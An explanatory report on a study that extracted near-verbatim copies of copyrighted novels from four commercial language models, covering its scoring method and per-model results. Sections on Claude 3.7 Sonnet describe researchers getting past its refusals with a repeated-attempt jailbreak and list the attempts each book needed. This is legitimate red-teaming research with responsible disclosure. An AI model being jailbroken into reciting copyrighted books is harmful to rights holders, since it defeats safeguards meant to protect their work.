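# Results for each model in the Stanford–Yale book extraction study

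## What was tested, on which models and when

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its maker trains it on an enormous amount of existing writing, which produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine the program's output. The weights mostly hold general information, such as grammar, facts, and the usual structure of a recipe or a court ruling, but they also hold some passages of the training text so exactly that the model can reproduce them. Because the training text includes books still under copyright, the extent of this memorization has become an issue in lawsuits against AI companies.

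In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang published *Extracting books from production language models*, a study in which they tried to extract entire books from commercial models. All four are at Stanford University, and Cooper is also at Yale. They report recovering 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

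Each figure is the near-verbatim recall (nv-recall) from a single run. Nv-recall is the share of the book's words that appear, in order, in long stretches of output that match the book almost exactly.

### Memorization, extraction and safeguards

Memorization means that a model's weights encode a specific piece of training text, so that someone can recover the text from the model. Extraction means getting the model to output memorized text word for word or nearly so. Extraction requires memorization, which requires that the text was in the training data, so a successful extraction is evidence that the model was trained on the text and memorized it. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence, because the weights may encode the passage even if the request did not bring it out.

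The companies have not disclosed exactly what they trained these models on, so Ahmed and colleagues had to infer from the models' output what was in the training data. They argue that when a model produces a long, nearly exact copy of a particular book after seeing only a few words of it, chance is not a serious explanation. They make this claim only for the passages they recovered, except in the case of four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost in full. For those, they claim that the whole book was in the training data.

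A production model is one that a company sells or offers to the public with safeguards in place, and whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A company can build safeguards into a model by training it to decline certain requests, and can add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, and a jailbreak is a request written to get past a refusal.

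Before this study, the best evidence about extracting whole books came from open-weight models. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, had reproduced the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It was not obvious that anyone could do the same with a commercial production model. Researchers using an open-weight model can see the probability it assigns to each possible next word and choose how to turn those probabilities into text, while customers of a production model see little beyond the response. Companies also train production models to hold a conversation, so they tend to respond to half a sentence instead of finishing it. Production models also have safeguards, some of which exist to stop them from reciting copyrighted text.

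Milad Nasr and colleagues had already extracted text from a production model, ChatGPT, in 2023, but their longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, a couple of pages of a novel. Laboratory tests usually use even shorter passages. Researchers give the model 50 tokens of a known text (a token is a word or part of a word) and check whether it reproduces the next 50, about 38 words, exactly. Ahmed and colleagues went further by attempting book-length extraction from systems that people were then paying to use.

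### The four models

The researchers accessed all four models through their makers' APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model and receive its output. They also ran some trials in the ordinary chat windows but left those out of the reported results.

| Model | Maker | Version tested | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | June 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | October 2024 |
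| Grok 3 | xAI | grok-3 | November 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | gemini-2.5-pro | January 2025 |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the point at which its training data end, according to its maker. The version names of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet include a date, which identifies one fixed release. The names of Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are undated, and a company can change which model an undated name refers to. For those two, the dates of the experiments are therefore part of the description of what the researchers tested.

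Ahmed and colleagues limited the experiments to about a month because companies often change their production systems. They first did exploratory runs to find the settings that recovered the most text from each model, then kept one set of settings per model for all the books in the main results. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero for every model. Several other settings differed between models.

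For each model and book, the paper mostly reports the single run that extracted the most text under the chosen settings. The percentages are therefore not averages, and they come with no measure of how much repeat runs would vary. They are not upper limits either, since the researchers do not claim to have extracted all the text that could be extracted.

### How a run went

Each attempt had two phases. In Phase 1, the researchers took the first sentence or two of a book, gave the model the beginning, and asked it to continue. They then compared the response with the part they had held back. The attempt passed if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of that part. This is a loose test on a very short text, and the researchers do not count a pass as extraction. They used it to decide whether to go on to Phase 2, because they had found in early trials that Phase 2 was not feasible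 below 60%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the unmodified Phase 1 request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers used a jailbreak on both.

In Phase 2, the researchers asked the model to continue, up to hundreds of times. They supplied no book text beyond the opening words, so any that followed came from the model, which could build only on those words and its own earlier output. They then joined all the responses in order and compared the result with the full text of the book.

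A run could stop in three ways:

- The model refused to continue.
- The output contained a sign that the book was over, such as the words "THE END".
- The run used up its budget of requests, or the company's server returned an error.

The meaning of a run's percentage depends on why the run stopped. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but not how much more of the book the weights contain. Server errors unrelated to the book cut short some of the Grok 3 runs. An "ending" doesn't always mean the model reached the end of the book, since a model that has drifted from the real text can still write a closing line.

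### The books

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books. Eleven are under copyright in the United States:

- *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* (J.K. Rowling)
- *1984* (George Orwell)
- *The Hobbit* (J.R.R. Tolkien)
- *The Catcher in the Rye* (J.D. Salinger)
- *A Game of Thrones* (George R.R. Martin)
- *Beloved* (Toni Morrison)
- *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown)
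- *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins)
- *Catch-22* (Joseph Heller)
- *The Duchess War* (Courtney Milan)

Two of the thirteen books, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. Most of the thirteen were chosen because Cooper and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so they are not a random sample.

The researchers took their reference copies from Books3, a collection of books that has circulated online since 2020. Every text on the list is therefore years older than the earliest of the four cutoffs, and each company could have trained on it. A successful extraction would show that a company did so.

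A fourteenth book, Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, served as a negative control, a case where the method should fail. It was released digitally on July 31, 2025, six months after the latest cutoff in the table. Phase 1 failed on it, as the researchers expected, which is good evidence that the models could not pass that phase by guessing how a novel might continue. The control never reached Phase 2, so it provides no evidence about that phase. There, the scoring rules have to guard against mistaking a skilled imitation for a copy over thousands of words of output.

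### Dates and disclosure

The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025. On September 9, before the experiments had finished, the researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI of the results and their plan to publish. (This date comes from the paper's main text; the abstract places the notice shortly after the experiments.) They promised to wait 90 days, a usual period in computer security that gives companies time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. The paper records no acknowledgment from xAI.

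On November 29 the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface. Routine retirement would explain this without any link to the disclosure. Anthropic had announced the model's retirement on October 28, according to *Model deprecations*, its list of retirement dates. The company also says there that it regularly retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

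The 90 days ended on December 9. The researchers then tried the procedure again and found that it still worked on some of the systems, but they did not say which. Ahmed and colleagues published the paper on January 6, 2026, with a short project page that gives the same four Harry Potter figures. One of the two lead authors, Cooper, worked full-time at Microsoft until December 2025. The paper discloses this and adds that the results should not be attributed to the company.

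### Whether the models are still available

By early December 2026, GPT-4.1 was the only tested model still generally available from its developer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). On October 14, OpenAI announced that API access will end on January 14, 2027.

Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 19, 2026, and requests for it on Anthropic's own platforms now fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, which can differ.

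The other two names still work, but requests for them go to other models. Requests for Grok 3 have gone to Grok 4.3 since May 15, 2026, according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. In September 2026, Google limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to people who had used it before, but said the model was not deprecated. That changed on November 2, and since December 1 Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the copy of its release notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

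Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), a news item for software developers, warned that a rerouted request keeps returning normal responses from a different model, whereas a shutdown would produce an error. Someone who repeated the Harry Potter test today under the name "grok-3" would get a percentage for Grok 4.3, and could easily mistake it for a failed or successful replication of the 2025 result.

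Outsiders can still try to reproduce only the smallest figure, GPT-4.1's 4.0%, through the maker's own API. For the others, they depend on what the researchers have released. Ahmed and colleagues published complete comparisons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output with *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain, and anyone can check those line by line. They did not release the long outputs for books under copyright, including the run behind the 95.8%. Checking that run may become possible again, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available at some point.

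## How an output is scored against the book

After a run, the researchers compare the book with all of the model's responses joined in order. Even a very good reproduction differs from the original in small ways, so almost none would pass a test that required an exact match. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B continued a passage with exactly the right words but ended on an ellipsis where Fitzgerald has a period, which an exact-match test counts as a failure.

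Counting every phrase the two texts share would be just as misleading, because any two English novels have many short phrases in common. The method therefore counts only long stretches of nearly identical text.

### Finding exact matches

The researchers' program first lightly cleans up both texts so that differences in typography aren't mistaken for differences in wording. It straightens curly quotation marks, makes different kinds of dash the same, deletes the underscores that mark italics in Books3 files, and puts everything in lower case. It doesn't correct spelling, and it leaves punctuation attached to the neighboring word, so "door" and "door," count as different words.

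The program then splits each text into a list of words and finds the longest run of words that appears in both. It marks this run as a block and repeats the search separately before and after it, until it finds no more matches. Each part of the book can belong to only one block, so a passage that appears twice in the output counts once. The blocks must also be in the same order in both texts.

### Joining blocks and dropping short ones

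One misplaced comma is enough to split a passage into two blocks. To repair such breaks, the program joins neighboring blocks and then drops the ones that are still too short. It does this twice, with different limits:

| Pass | Largest gap it will join across | Largest difference between the two gaps | Shortest block it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Second | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

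The gap between two blocks has to be within the limit in both the book and the output. The two gaps also have to be nearly the same length, which helps prevent the program from joining passages that don't belong together.

The first pass joins matching passages separated by trivial differences, such as a changed punctuation mark, and then removes short coincidental matches. These must be removed before the program allows larger gaps. Two descriptions of the same scene often have "the" or "he said" in about the same places, and a program that could skip 10 words at a time might join those words into a long false match. The second pass can then safely join passages across a slightly reworded phrase. The last filter keeps only passages of at least 100 words, which are long enough to be evidence of memorization.

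A passage from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output for *Frankenstein* passes all these steps. The search found six exact runs, separated by small differences in formatting. The first pass joined four of them, which left three blocks of at least 20 words each. None had 100 words, but the second pass joined them into one block with 141 matching words, which counts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's output for *The Da Vinci Code* was 16,979 words long. The search found exact matches in it, but they were short and coincidental. The filters removed all of them, so the run's total is zero.

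The researchers tried several other limits and concluded that shorter minimum lengths and a larger gap in the second pass would also have been reasonable. They chose the strictest version that still kept passages that were broken up only by punctuation.

### Matched, missing and additional words

The program adds up the matching words in the surviving blocks, and the other measures follow from that total. Claude's run on *1984* produced 99,071 words, and the researchers' copy of the book has 100,024:

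| Measure | Formula | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *1984* |
|---|---|---|
| Matched words | matching words in all surviving blocks | 95,512 |
| nv-recall | matched words ÷ words in the book | 95,512 ÷ 100,024 = 95.5% |
| Missing words | words in the book − matched words | 100,024 − 95,512 = 4,512 |
| Additional words | words in the output − matched words | 99,071 − 95,512 = 3,559 |

On their project page, Ahmed and colleagues describe nv-recall more loosely, as the proportion of near-verbatim blocks "shared by both the book and the generation". The formula is more precise: it counts words, not blocks, and divides by the length of the book alone. (The figures for *1984* are consistent with one another, but for some other books, including the first Harry Potter, the paper's detailed counts don't match its headline percentages.)

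"Missing" and "additional" describe text left over after the matching, and don't always mean that the model left something out or made something up. If the output has one wrong word in the middle of a long correct passage, the book's word counts as missing and the model's word as additional.

The length of the book also depends on what the file includes. Cooper and colleagues note that the Books3 copy of *1984* has an editor's foreword and an appendix, and that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized neither. Some of the 4,512 missing words may therefore come from material outside the novel.

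Confusing the three counts can reverse a result. Claude reproduced 16,501 of the 292,416 words in *A Game of Thrones*, the most of any model, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reproduced at most a few hundred. The Decoder, a technology news site, published the paper's chart for the book but wrote in the caption that GPT-4.1 and Gemini had extracted nearly the entire text and Claude only a fraction. The caption writer had apparently read the bars for missing words as counts of extracted words.

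### What the score leaves out

The score undercounts in several ways, mostly by design:

- **Text out of order.** If the model reproduces a chapter in the wrong place, the program may not match it. The same words then count as both missing and additional.
- **Repeats.** A second copy of a passage counts as additional words, even though it is also memorized text.
- **Words in the gaps.** When the program joins two blocks, it doesn't count the words between them. The *Frankenstein* block covers 150 words of the book but adds only 141 to the total.
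- **Shorter passages.** A perfect copy of 80 words in a row counts for nothing unless it joins up with another block.

The last rule can have a large effect. Suppose a model reproduced a whole novel in perfect 90-word stretches, with 11 wrong words after each. The output would contain nearly nine-tenths of the book, but its nv-recall would be 0%, because the gaps would be one word too long for the blocks to be joined and every block would be too short to keep. Real output is unlikely to be so regular, but an output can score zero and still contain text from the book.

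A high score can also make the copy look better than it is. Claude's highest nv-recall was for *The Great Gatsby*, where it reproduced 46,972 of 48,177 words, or 97.5%. The output also contained 5,220 additional words, a tenth of its length. Some of these are repeats, including long stretches of duplicated text on pages 114 to 132 of the published comparison.

The nv-recall formula leaves out additional words, so an output could contain every word of a book along with an equal amount of invented text and still score 100%. To judge how clean a copy is, a reader needs the number of additional words as well as the percentage.

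### Why the minimum is 100 words

Researchers generally accept an exact match of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, as evidence of memorization. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* why much shorter matches aren't enough. Each extra word multiplies the number of ways a sentence could have continued, so the chance of a coincidental match falls steeply with length.

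In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended, and had the model continue each one. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly, and the false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%. At 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out not to be new to the model.

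A block of 100 words is about 130 to 140 tokens, more than two and a half times the usual minimum. But the usual test requires an exact match and this one allows gaps, so a 100-word block could in principle contain no exact run of 38 words. The researchers therefore tried an extra check on how closely the text in the smallest gaps resembled the book. They left it out because it made no substantive difference to the results.

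Another study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), uses a much lower bar. It reports "book memorization coverage", the share of a book's words that fall within at least one matching run of five or more words, with matches pooled from a hundred responses to each excerpt.

GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* has a pale shape among the trees, as the book does, and then a sentence that starts "A shadow emerged from the". The book has the same five words but continues differently. Those words would meet a five-word minimum, even though Ahmed and colleagues give the passage as an example of text that is not extraction.

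Cooper, also a lead author of the book extraction study, wrote the note to criticize this measure. Cooper points out that 24 of the rival study's 243 results have coverage of 20% to 51%, even though no single response behind them contained more than 20 consecutive words from its excerpt. Other responses in that study contain hundreds of consecutive words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. But the study's coverage percentages are not comparable with nv-recall. Coverage can come from scattered fragments that someone would need the book to put in order, whereas nv-recall counts long passages, already in order, from one extraction run.

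### From the output to the training data

nv-recall measures only how much two texts match. The researchers have to rule out other ways the model could have produced the matching text before they can conclude that a company trained the model on the book's text.

An output can match the book because the passage was in the request. A model will repeat almost any sentence on demand, including one it has never seen, so repeating a passage from the request isn't evidence of memorization. In this study, the researchers supplied nothing from the book beyond its opening words.

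A model with a good command of English is also unlikely to have produced the long matching blocks by guessing. Even if it could guess the next token of an unfamiliar novel correctly nine times out of ten, which would be extraordinarily good, its chance of getting 50 tokens in a row would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For 135 tokens, roughly 100 words, the chance would be about 1 in 1.5 million. Many of the blocks in the study are far longer than that, and some run to thousands of words.

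A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a passage verbatim by chance. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training cutoff. They measured the probability that the model would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly at about 62,000 places in the book. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the highest probability was around 1 in 10 quadrillion.

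If the words came from neither the request nor guesswork, they must have come from the model's weights, and therefore from its training data.

The last step needs some care, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). (This is a different Liu, and two co-authors, Koyejo and Liang, also worked on the book extraction study.) The team trained language models, identified passages that the models could complete exactly, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

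The explanation was that the deletion had missed near-duplicates of these passages. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of the passages and found a near-duplicate every time. When they removed all text that had even five tokens in a row in common with a passage, the share fell to about 1%, and more of what remained consisted of predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The test also required the models to produce only 25 tokens, or about 19 words.

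In another experiment, the same team trained models on garbled copies of passages of about 1,000 characters, for example with many tokens replaced at random. Although no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, the models could then produce the second half of a passage (a little under 100 words) when given the first half. But the researchers had made every copy from the original passage, so its content was still in the training data.

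For a novel, a long match is good evidence that the training data contained the passage in the same or nearly the same words. It doesn't show whether the model learned the passage from Books3, another copy of the book, or quotations on websites.

Cooper and colleagues extracted a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Microsoft's Phi 4, although the model was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The passages were quotations within the book, including some from the King James Bible and one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably memorized them from other sources.

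A model could have learned a passage from scattered quotations of the book, so Ahmed and colleagues limit their claim to the passages they recovered. They make an exception for the four books that Claude reproduced almost in full, because scattered quotations are not a plausible source for that much text.

### How much the negative control adds

The negative control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel too new to be in the training data. All four models failed Phase 1 on it, as expected. But it is only one book, and all four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3, so failure in Phase 1 is not unique to books the models have never seen. In the formal test that Cooper and colleagues later set out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, N controls can't establish a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1), which is 50% for a single control. According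 to that paper, earlier studies generally treated such comparisons as informal checks, if they ran them at all. The control in the book study is also best understood as an informal check.

The control also stopped before Phase 2, so the researchers never calculated nv-recall for a book that was certainly new to the models. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for not running its full procedure on such books. The Stanford–Yale study has the same gap, although its 100-word minimum makes false matches much less likely.

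Some of the unsuccessful runs partly fill this gap. In these, the models often left the book's text and wrote their own version, using its characters, themes and parts of its plot. If the scoring counted imitation as copying, these outputs would have scored well. Grok 3 wrote 26,454 words after the opening of *Beloved*, and none counted as matched. Claude wrote 74,597 words after the opening of *Catch-22*, and 243 counted as matched. Even if all 243 were false matches, they would make up only 0.3% of the output.

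## Claude 3.7 Sonnet: four books almost complete

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the study's largest figures. It reproduced four books nearly from beginning to end, though only after the researchers had got past an initial refusal. (That doesn't by itself mean it memorized more than its rivals.)

### The Harry Potter run

Claude failed to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when the researchers simply asked, so they used a jailbreak that takes repeated attempts, allowing up to 10,000 per book. Attempt 258 reproduced all of the held-back text in one unbroken run; the test required only 60%.

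In Phase 2 the researchers asked the model to continue 480 times. The joined responses came to 78,422 words, slightly fewer than the book's 82,382. The paper reports an nv-recall of 95.8%, but its detailed counts give 76,001 matched words, or 92.3% of the book. On either figure, Claude reproduced more than nine-tenths of the novel after seeing only its opening words.

The longest near-verbatim block had 6,658 matching words. The novel's 17 chapters average just under 5,000 words, so at one point the model reproduced more than a typical chapter's length of text without departing from it by more than a few words at a time. Only 2,421 words of the output, about 3%, fell outside the matching blocks.

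Phase 2 cost about $120. The Decoder attributes this to the processing of long contexts, the text a model has to read before it writes the next piece. The token counts support this explanation. Claude wrote about 118,000 tokens in the whole run, but the requests sent to it totaled 29 million. The average request was about 60,000 tokens, roughly half the length of the finished output, as you would expect if each request included everything written so far.

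The $120 is an estimate because Anthropic's bills gave only daily totals. The researchers divided each day's charge among their runs according to the number of tokens each used. The bills also included an extra charge for long requests, which the researchers could not find explained in the public price list.

### The other nearly complete books

Claude came about as close to the full text of three more books:

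| Book | U.S. copyright | Requests to continue | Approximate cost | Words in book | Words in output | Reported nv-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | Public domain | 317 | $40 | 48,177 | 52,192 | 97.5% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | In copyright | 480 | $120 | 82,382 | 78,422 | 95.8% |
| *1984* | In copyright | 538 | $113 | 100,024 | 99,071 | 95.5% |
| *Frankenstein* | Public domain | 374 | $55 | 69,704 | 69,353 | 94.3% |

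The costs allow only rough comparisons. The Harry Potter run appears to have cost more than the *1984* run, although its requests contained fewer tokens (29 million against 37 million). This may be due to the extra charge for long requests or to how the researchers divided the daily bills.

All four runs stopped before using up their budget of 600 requests, and none stopped because of a refusal. In early trials the researchers had noticed that Claude often added "THE END" after reproducing an entire book, which gave them the idea of treating such phrases as a signal to stop. They had first watched for the book's actual last sentence, but they wanted to run the extraction without using any of the book's text after the opening.

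The *Gatsby* run has the highest score of the four, but about a tenth of its output lies outside the matching blocks, partly because it repeats pages. For the other three books, the share is 3% to 5%.

The *Gatsby* output has 5,220 additional words, while only 1,205 words of the book are missing. Even if the additional words included all the missing ones, out of place or in pieces too short to count, at least 4,015 would still be repeats or text that isn't in the novel. The researchers acknowledge that they did not extract a pristine copy.

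### *The Hobbit*: 70% of the book and 100,000 other words

The result for *The Hobbit* is harder to interpret. Claude was still producing text from the book late in the run, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000 requests. The run used all 1,000 and cost about $135.

By then the model had written 167,153 words for a novel of 95,343. Of the model's words, 66,891 matched the novel, for an nv-recall of 70.2%. The 100,262 words that didn't match were more than the length of the novel.

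The model had clearly memorized much of the book. Its longest block had 8,835 matching words, well above the longest in the Harry Potter run. With *1984*, the model seems to have gone through the book once and stopped, but it did not do that here.

The surplus could contain genuine text that the score leaves out (repeats, passages out of order and passages too short to count) as well as Claude's imitation of the book. The researchers often found imitation in samples of additional text from their experiments, but they did not measure how common it was and give no breakdown for *The Hobbit*.

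The program failed to match 28,452 words of the book. Even if the surplus contained all of them, the same arithmetic as for *Gatsby* leaves at least 71,810 words that were either repeats or not Tolkien's. The counts don't show how many were of each kind. Repeats would be further evidence of memorization, while imitation would show only that the model had learned the story and could write in its style.

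The researchers mention that one could find out by running the scoring program again on the text left over from the first pass. A repeated chapter would show up as a new match. Outsiders can't do this without the unreleased output.

The 70.2% is therefore a sound measure of how much of the book came out in order, but it describes the model's output poorly. Only 40% of the output matched the book, against 97% in the Harry Potter run, and a reader without a copy of *The Hobbit* would have trouble telling which 40%. The run was also allowed more requests than Claude's others. Three of those ended at exactly 600 requests and might have scored higher with 400 more.

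### How well the refusal held

The number of attempts needed to get a good response in Phase 1 varied enormously:

| Attempt with the best score | Books |
|---|---|
| 6 | *1984*, *The Great Gatsby*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* |
| 23 | *The Hobbit*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* |
| 43 | *Frankenstein* |
| 258 | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* |
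| 2,143 | *The Da Vinci Code* |

The table lists the attempt that produced the best score for each book, so an earlier one may already have passed. For half of the twelve books, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped refusing within six attempts. The table omits *The Duchess War* because no attempt on it passed.

Copyright status doesn't explain how many attempts a book took in Phase 1. The public-domain *Frankenstein* took 43, while the copyrighted *1984* took six. A quick success in Phase 1 also didn't mean that Claude would reproduce much of the book. *Beloved* took six attempts too, but Claude reproduced about 2% of it.

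An attempt can fail because Claude refuses or because it complies but gets the words wrong, so the table is not purely a measure of how firmly Claude refused. Claude's best responses were perfect for ten of the twelve books. The exceptions were *The Catcher in the Rye*, at 61%, and *The Da Vinci Code*, at 65%, both barely above the pass mark. The 2,143 attempts for *The Da Vinci Code* may have been due as much to weak memorization of the opening as to a strong safeguard. Claude later reproduced less than 1% of that book.

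In some early Phase 2 trials on Harry Potter, Claude started continuing the book but then refused partway through. These refusals stopped after the researchers changed their setup. Once Claude had continued the first sentence or two, none of the twelve final runs ended in a refusal, even though most involved hundreds of requests for the next part of a book.

Cooper told the Financial Times that it "was a surprise" that the models could memorize entire texts despite their guardrails. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who commented on the research, argued that companies that build safeguards against extraction must know that their models have something to extract.

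### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to respond when the Financial Times asked for comment in February 2026. Heikkilä (2026) reports in *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* that the company called the jailbreak impractical for normal users and said that extracting the text would take more effort than buying it. The company also said that its model learns how words and strings in the training data relate to one another and keeps no copies of particular datasets.

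The point about effort is largely right. Nobody who just wants to read Harry Potter would spend $120 and send hundreds of requests for an incomplete copy. Ahmed and colleagues had already conceded this in January, repeating a remark from the earlier study of open-weight models that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

Some results make the technique look easier and cheaper than the Harry Potter run suggests. Six attempts were enough for several books, the jailbreak itself cost little, and extracting *Gatsby* cost about $40. The researchers also found that the procedure worked in Anthropic's ordinary chat interface. It still took deliberate effort, and someone who wants to read a novel would have no reason to go to that trouble.

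But the effort involved doesn't affect whether the model memorized the books. Seven weeks before Anthropic's statement, the researchers had written that no extraction could have succeeded if the model had not memorized the text during training. A jailbreak can change whether a model complies with a request, but it can't supply 95,512 words of *1984*, in order, to a model that has not learned them. The difficulty of the method does affect how often customers are likely to receive a copied book, which the study did not try to measure.

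The statement that the model stores no copies of datasets is harder to assess, because it depends on what counts as storing a copy. If it means that Claude's weights don't contain a folder of text files, the researchers would agree. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that language models don't keep information in a familiar database format. The weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, which is close to Anthropic's own description.

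The two accounts disagree about what those relationships can amount to. Lemley and Cooper argue that when a model has memorized a work, the relationships are strong enough that the model could generate the work in many circumstances. They take successful extraction as evidence that the weights encode the work "in some form". So a model can memorize a book by learning its patterns thoroughly enough to reproduce the exact words.

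Both authors have been involved in the dispute. Cooper helped lead the extraction study, and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who commented on a draft of it, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, including the defendant in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley was unsure how to describe this. He said the model might "contain" a copy of a book, or it might hold instructions for creating one on request. Both descriptions are consistent with what Claude did in the Harry Potter run and with Anthropic's statement.

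## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3: the two models that needed no jailbreak

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when the researchers simply asked, and each went on to reproduce more than two-thirds of it. Google and xAI therefore can't answer the study as Anthropic could, by pointing to a jailbreak that Anthropic called impractical for normal users.

### What "no jailbreak" means

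"Needed no jailbreak" refers only to Phase 1, in which Ahmed and colleagues simply asked the models to continue a book's opening. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Grok 3 refused for any book, so the researchers never tried a jailbreak on them.

The researchers were surprised that these models needed no jailbreak, both because of the safeguards and because conversational models tend not to finish a fragment of text. The jailbreak had helped overcome that tendency in the other two models.

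Neither model refused, so a failure in Phase 1 can only mean that the model got the words wrong, as both did on *The Duchess War*. Both passed on the other twelve books, but this is a modest result because the test covers only a sentence or two, and the opening lines of famous novels are among the most quoted.

The prompt asked outright for the book's text, which the researchers accept some people would call atypical use. So the result doesn't show that a customer who asks Gemini a question about Harry Potter is likely to receive a chapter. The lack of a jailbreak may still matter in court, since Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward.

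The researchers also didn't test whether a jailbreak would have changed the results for these two models. They say that it might have.

Press accounts slightly overstated the finding. *Autocomplete*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reported that Gemini and Grok followed the instruction "without further prompt engineering". That is true of Phase 1, but Phase 2 took a good deal of adjustment with Gemini. According to a heading in The Decoder, the two models handed over books "without resistance", but a filter cut off early trials with Gemini. The plural "books" is also an overstatement, because neither model scored above 15% on the eleven other books that reached Phase 2.

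### The two Harry Potter runs

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported nv-recall | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| nv-recall from the detailed counts | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Requests to continue | 171 | 52 |
| Approximate cost of Phase 2 | $2.44 | $8.16 |
| Words in output | 75,935 | 72,078 |
| Matched words | 60,974 | 56,870 |
| Missing words | 21,408 | 25,512 |
| Additional words | 14,961 | 15,208 |
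| Matched words in the longest block | 9,070 | 6,337 |

As with Claude's run on this book, the reported percentages are slightly higher than those calculated from the detailed counts, but the difference is too small to affect the overall result.

Gemini's longest block, or stretch without a substantial departure from the text, is 9,070 words, nearly as long as two average chapters of the novel. The paper lists the longest block for sixteen runs (four models on four books), and this one exceeds all the others, including those in Claude's nearly complete copies of *Frankenstein* and the same Harry Potter book. Gemini still recovered less of the novel overall than Claude did.

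Like any near-verbatim block, it may contain small gaps, but a block this long is still new for a production model. Even Grok's longest block is about nine times as long as the longest passage Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT in 2023, though Grok's was measured by a looser standard.

About a fifth of each model's output lies outside the matching blocks, compared with 3% for Claude. As in Claude's run on *The Hobbit*, this text could be genuine text that the score leaves out or imitation, and the researchers don't say how much is each.

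The length of each output limits how much copied text the score could have missed. Gemini's output is 6,447 words shorter than the novel, so it lacks at least that many of the book's words. By the detailed counts, it therefore contains between 74% and 92% of the book. The same reasoning gives a range of 69% to 87% for Grok. The upper ends are very unlikely, since they would require every unmatched word in the output to come from the novel.

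heise online presents the headline percentages as "text similarity", but nv-recall takes no account of the surplus.

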